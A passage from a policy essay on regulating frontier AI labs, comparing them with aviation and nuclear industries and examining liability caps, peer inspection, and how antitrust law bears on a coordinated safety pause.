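Early aviation shows why a careful company might want regulation. In 1923, stunt pilots known as barnstormers had 179 accidents, which killed 85 people. The pilots opposed federal licensing, but aircraft manufacturers wanted it because people who associated flying with death would not buy airline tickets. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, and the accident rate in the 1930s was about a tenth of the previous decade's. The act probably helped, although aircraft were improving and airlines were replacing barnstormers at the same time.

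Current proposals for AI differ in how much they would require. Axios reported that Amodei wants mandatory tests for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A draft federal bill would cover developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. It would require them to publish a safety framework, issue a safety report before each new frontier model, and report accidents to a federal centre.

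Duties like these would do less to counter downward pressure on safety than a test that a model must pass, because a lab can publish a report and still release a dangerous model. A lab can also follow a rule without becoming safer. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance hid a habit of "strategic overlooking" of inconvenient risks.

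If the required minimum resembled the demanding tests a lab already runs, that lab would have little extra work to do, while its competitors would have to catch up. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. That concern is reasonable for rules that mainly add paperwork, because small developers would find compliance hardest to afford. Applying the tests only to models with dangerous capabilities would reduce the concern.

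### Liability and the limits of a company's assets

American negligence law already offers some protection against a race to the bottom. Courts consider what was reasonable as well as what was customary, according to Kierans and colleagues. In a 1932 case, a court faulted a tugboat's owner for having no working radio receiver on board, although many tugboats had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo.

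By the same reasoning, a lab could not defend a missing safeguard merely by showing that its rivals lacked it too. If one lab adopted an effective and affordable safeguard, a court might treat that as evidence that the others should have adopted it too. Good documentation would help a careful lab defend itself and buy insurance, though opponents could quote its published promises against it.

Liability works poorly when a disaster causes more damage than the responsible company can pay for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab with $10 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the lab's own expected loss is at most $100 million. Liability alone gives the lab no reason to spend more than that on prevention.

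Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has capped US nuclear operators' liability at the most insurance the industry can obtain, which helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the damage. Kierans and colleagues suggest offering labs a similar cap in return for certified safety practice. The certification would have to be demanding, because a cap alone reduces what a reckless lab would have to pay for the harm it causes.

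The Cruise case also suggests that lawsuits are a modest deterrent. The company's reported settlement with the injured woman cost it far less than being unable to operate. Many AI harms would be harder to trace to one company, and an American judgment may be hard to enforce against a foreign lab.

### Inspection by competitors

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the companies that ran American nuclear plants began inspecting one another. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspection teams include staff from other companies' plants. The institute grades each plant and discusses the result privately with the plant's managers, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. The companies had a strong motive because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them.

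Private criticism was not always enough. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before federal regulators shut it down in 1987, after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty. Peer inspectors can find problems that a regulator misses, but a determined company may ignore their findings unless someone has the power to close its plant.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises the same objection about AI. Amodei had compared METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties.

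AI labs have taken a small step towards mutual inspection. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Felstead points out that the tests covered only models that were already public. A risk-tolerant lab could agree to such tests without revealing its most dangerous work.

Deeper access would be riskier for AI labs than it was for nuclear operators. Most American electricity companies served separate territories, so a visiting engineer usually didn't work for a competitor. AI labs do compete for the same customers, and could lose valuable secrets. An independent inspector would reduce that risk, and could also give each lab the early warning about its rivals' progress that pacing requires in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

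### When competition law gets in the way

Competition law does not forbid most joint safety work. Felstead thinks testing one another's models or sharing incident reports is unlikely to raise serious concerns, as long as labs do not also exchange pricing plans or release dates. The lawyer Evan Miller agrees that labs have more room to cooperate than the public debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

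A joint slowdown is legally much riskier. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them, and they could see an agreement to stop developing models as a limit on output.

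The risk depends on how labs arrange the pause. Felstead examined four designs proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a failed safety test triggers a pause:

- If each lab decides alone whether to pause, there is little risk because there is no agreement.
- If the labs sign a contract to pause, a court could treat it as an illegal limit on output.
- If each lab signs separately with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test can still halt another lab's work.
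- If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

The central difficulty, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, is that the commitments, notifications, verification and penalties that would make a pause credible would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement.

Courts may not accept safety as a defence for an agreement between competitors. An association of engineers banned its members from competitive bidding and argued that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Judges might treat AI differently because a disaster could harm people who never bought the product, but a lab's lawyers can't assume they will.

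On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman replied two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, but they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

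### The proposed remedies

The narrowest remedy would protect the exchange of information. In July 2026, Schiff and Banks (2026) proposed the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill on sharing information about the risks of frontier models. According to PolicyRisk, it would give companies a defence in antitrust suits if they proved that they had acted in good faith and only for security. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction, and price-fixing would remain illegal. The bill would help labs investigate risks together, though they can probably do much of that already. Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, offered in the House of Representatives, would also cover coordination on delay.

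Felstead suggests changing the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act requires courts to judge joint research under the more lenient rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. It excludes agreements that restrict marketing or distribution, so Congress would need to add an exception for temporary, reviewable safety pauses.

Regulators could also explain what they consider legal. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged the agencies to include safe harbours for AI safety. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. One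 expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Guidance is quick to issue and easy to correct, but it would not bind private plaintiffs such as the four consumers.

A broad antitrust exemption has little official support. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for an exemption while lobbying for new rules. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when it called for a slowdown. A pause that kept the labs in their current order would benefit the leader, whatever its motives.

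A legal duty to stop at specified danger thresholds would avoid most of these problems. The government would set the conditions, so the labs would not need to agree among themselves, and a careful lab would not have to wonder whether its domestic competitors would stop too. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Foreign labs could still continue unless their own governments adopted a similar rule.
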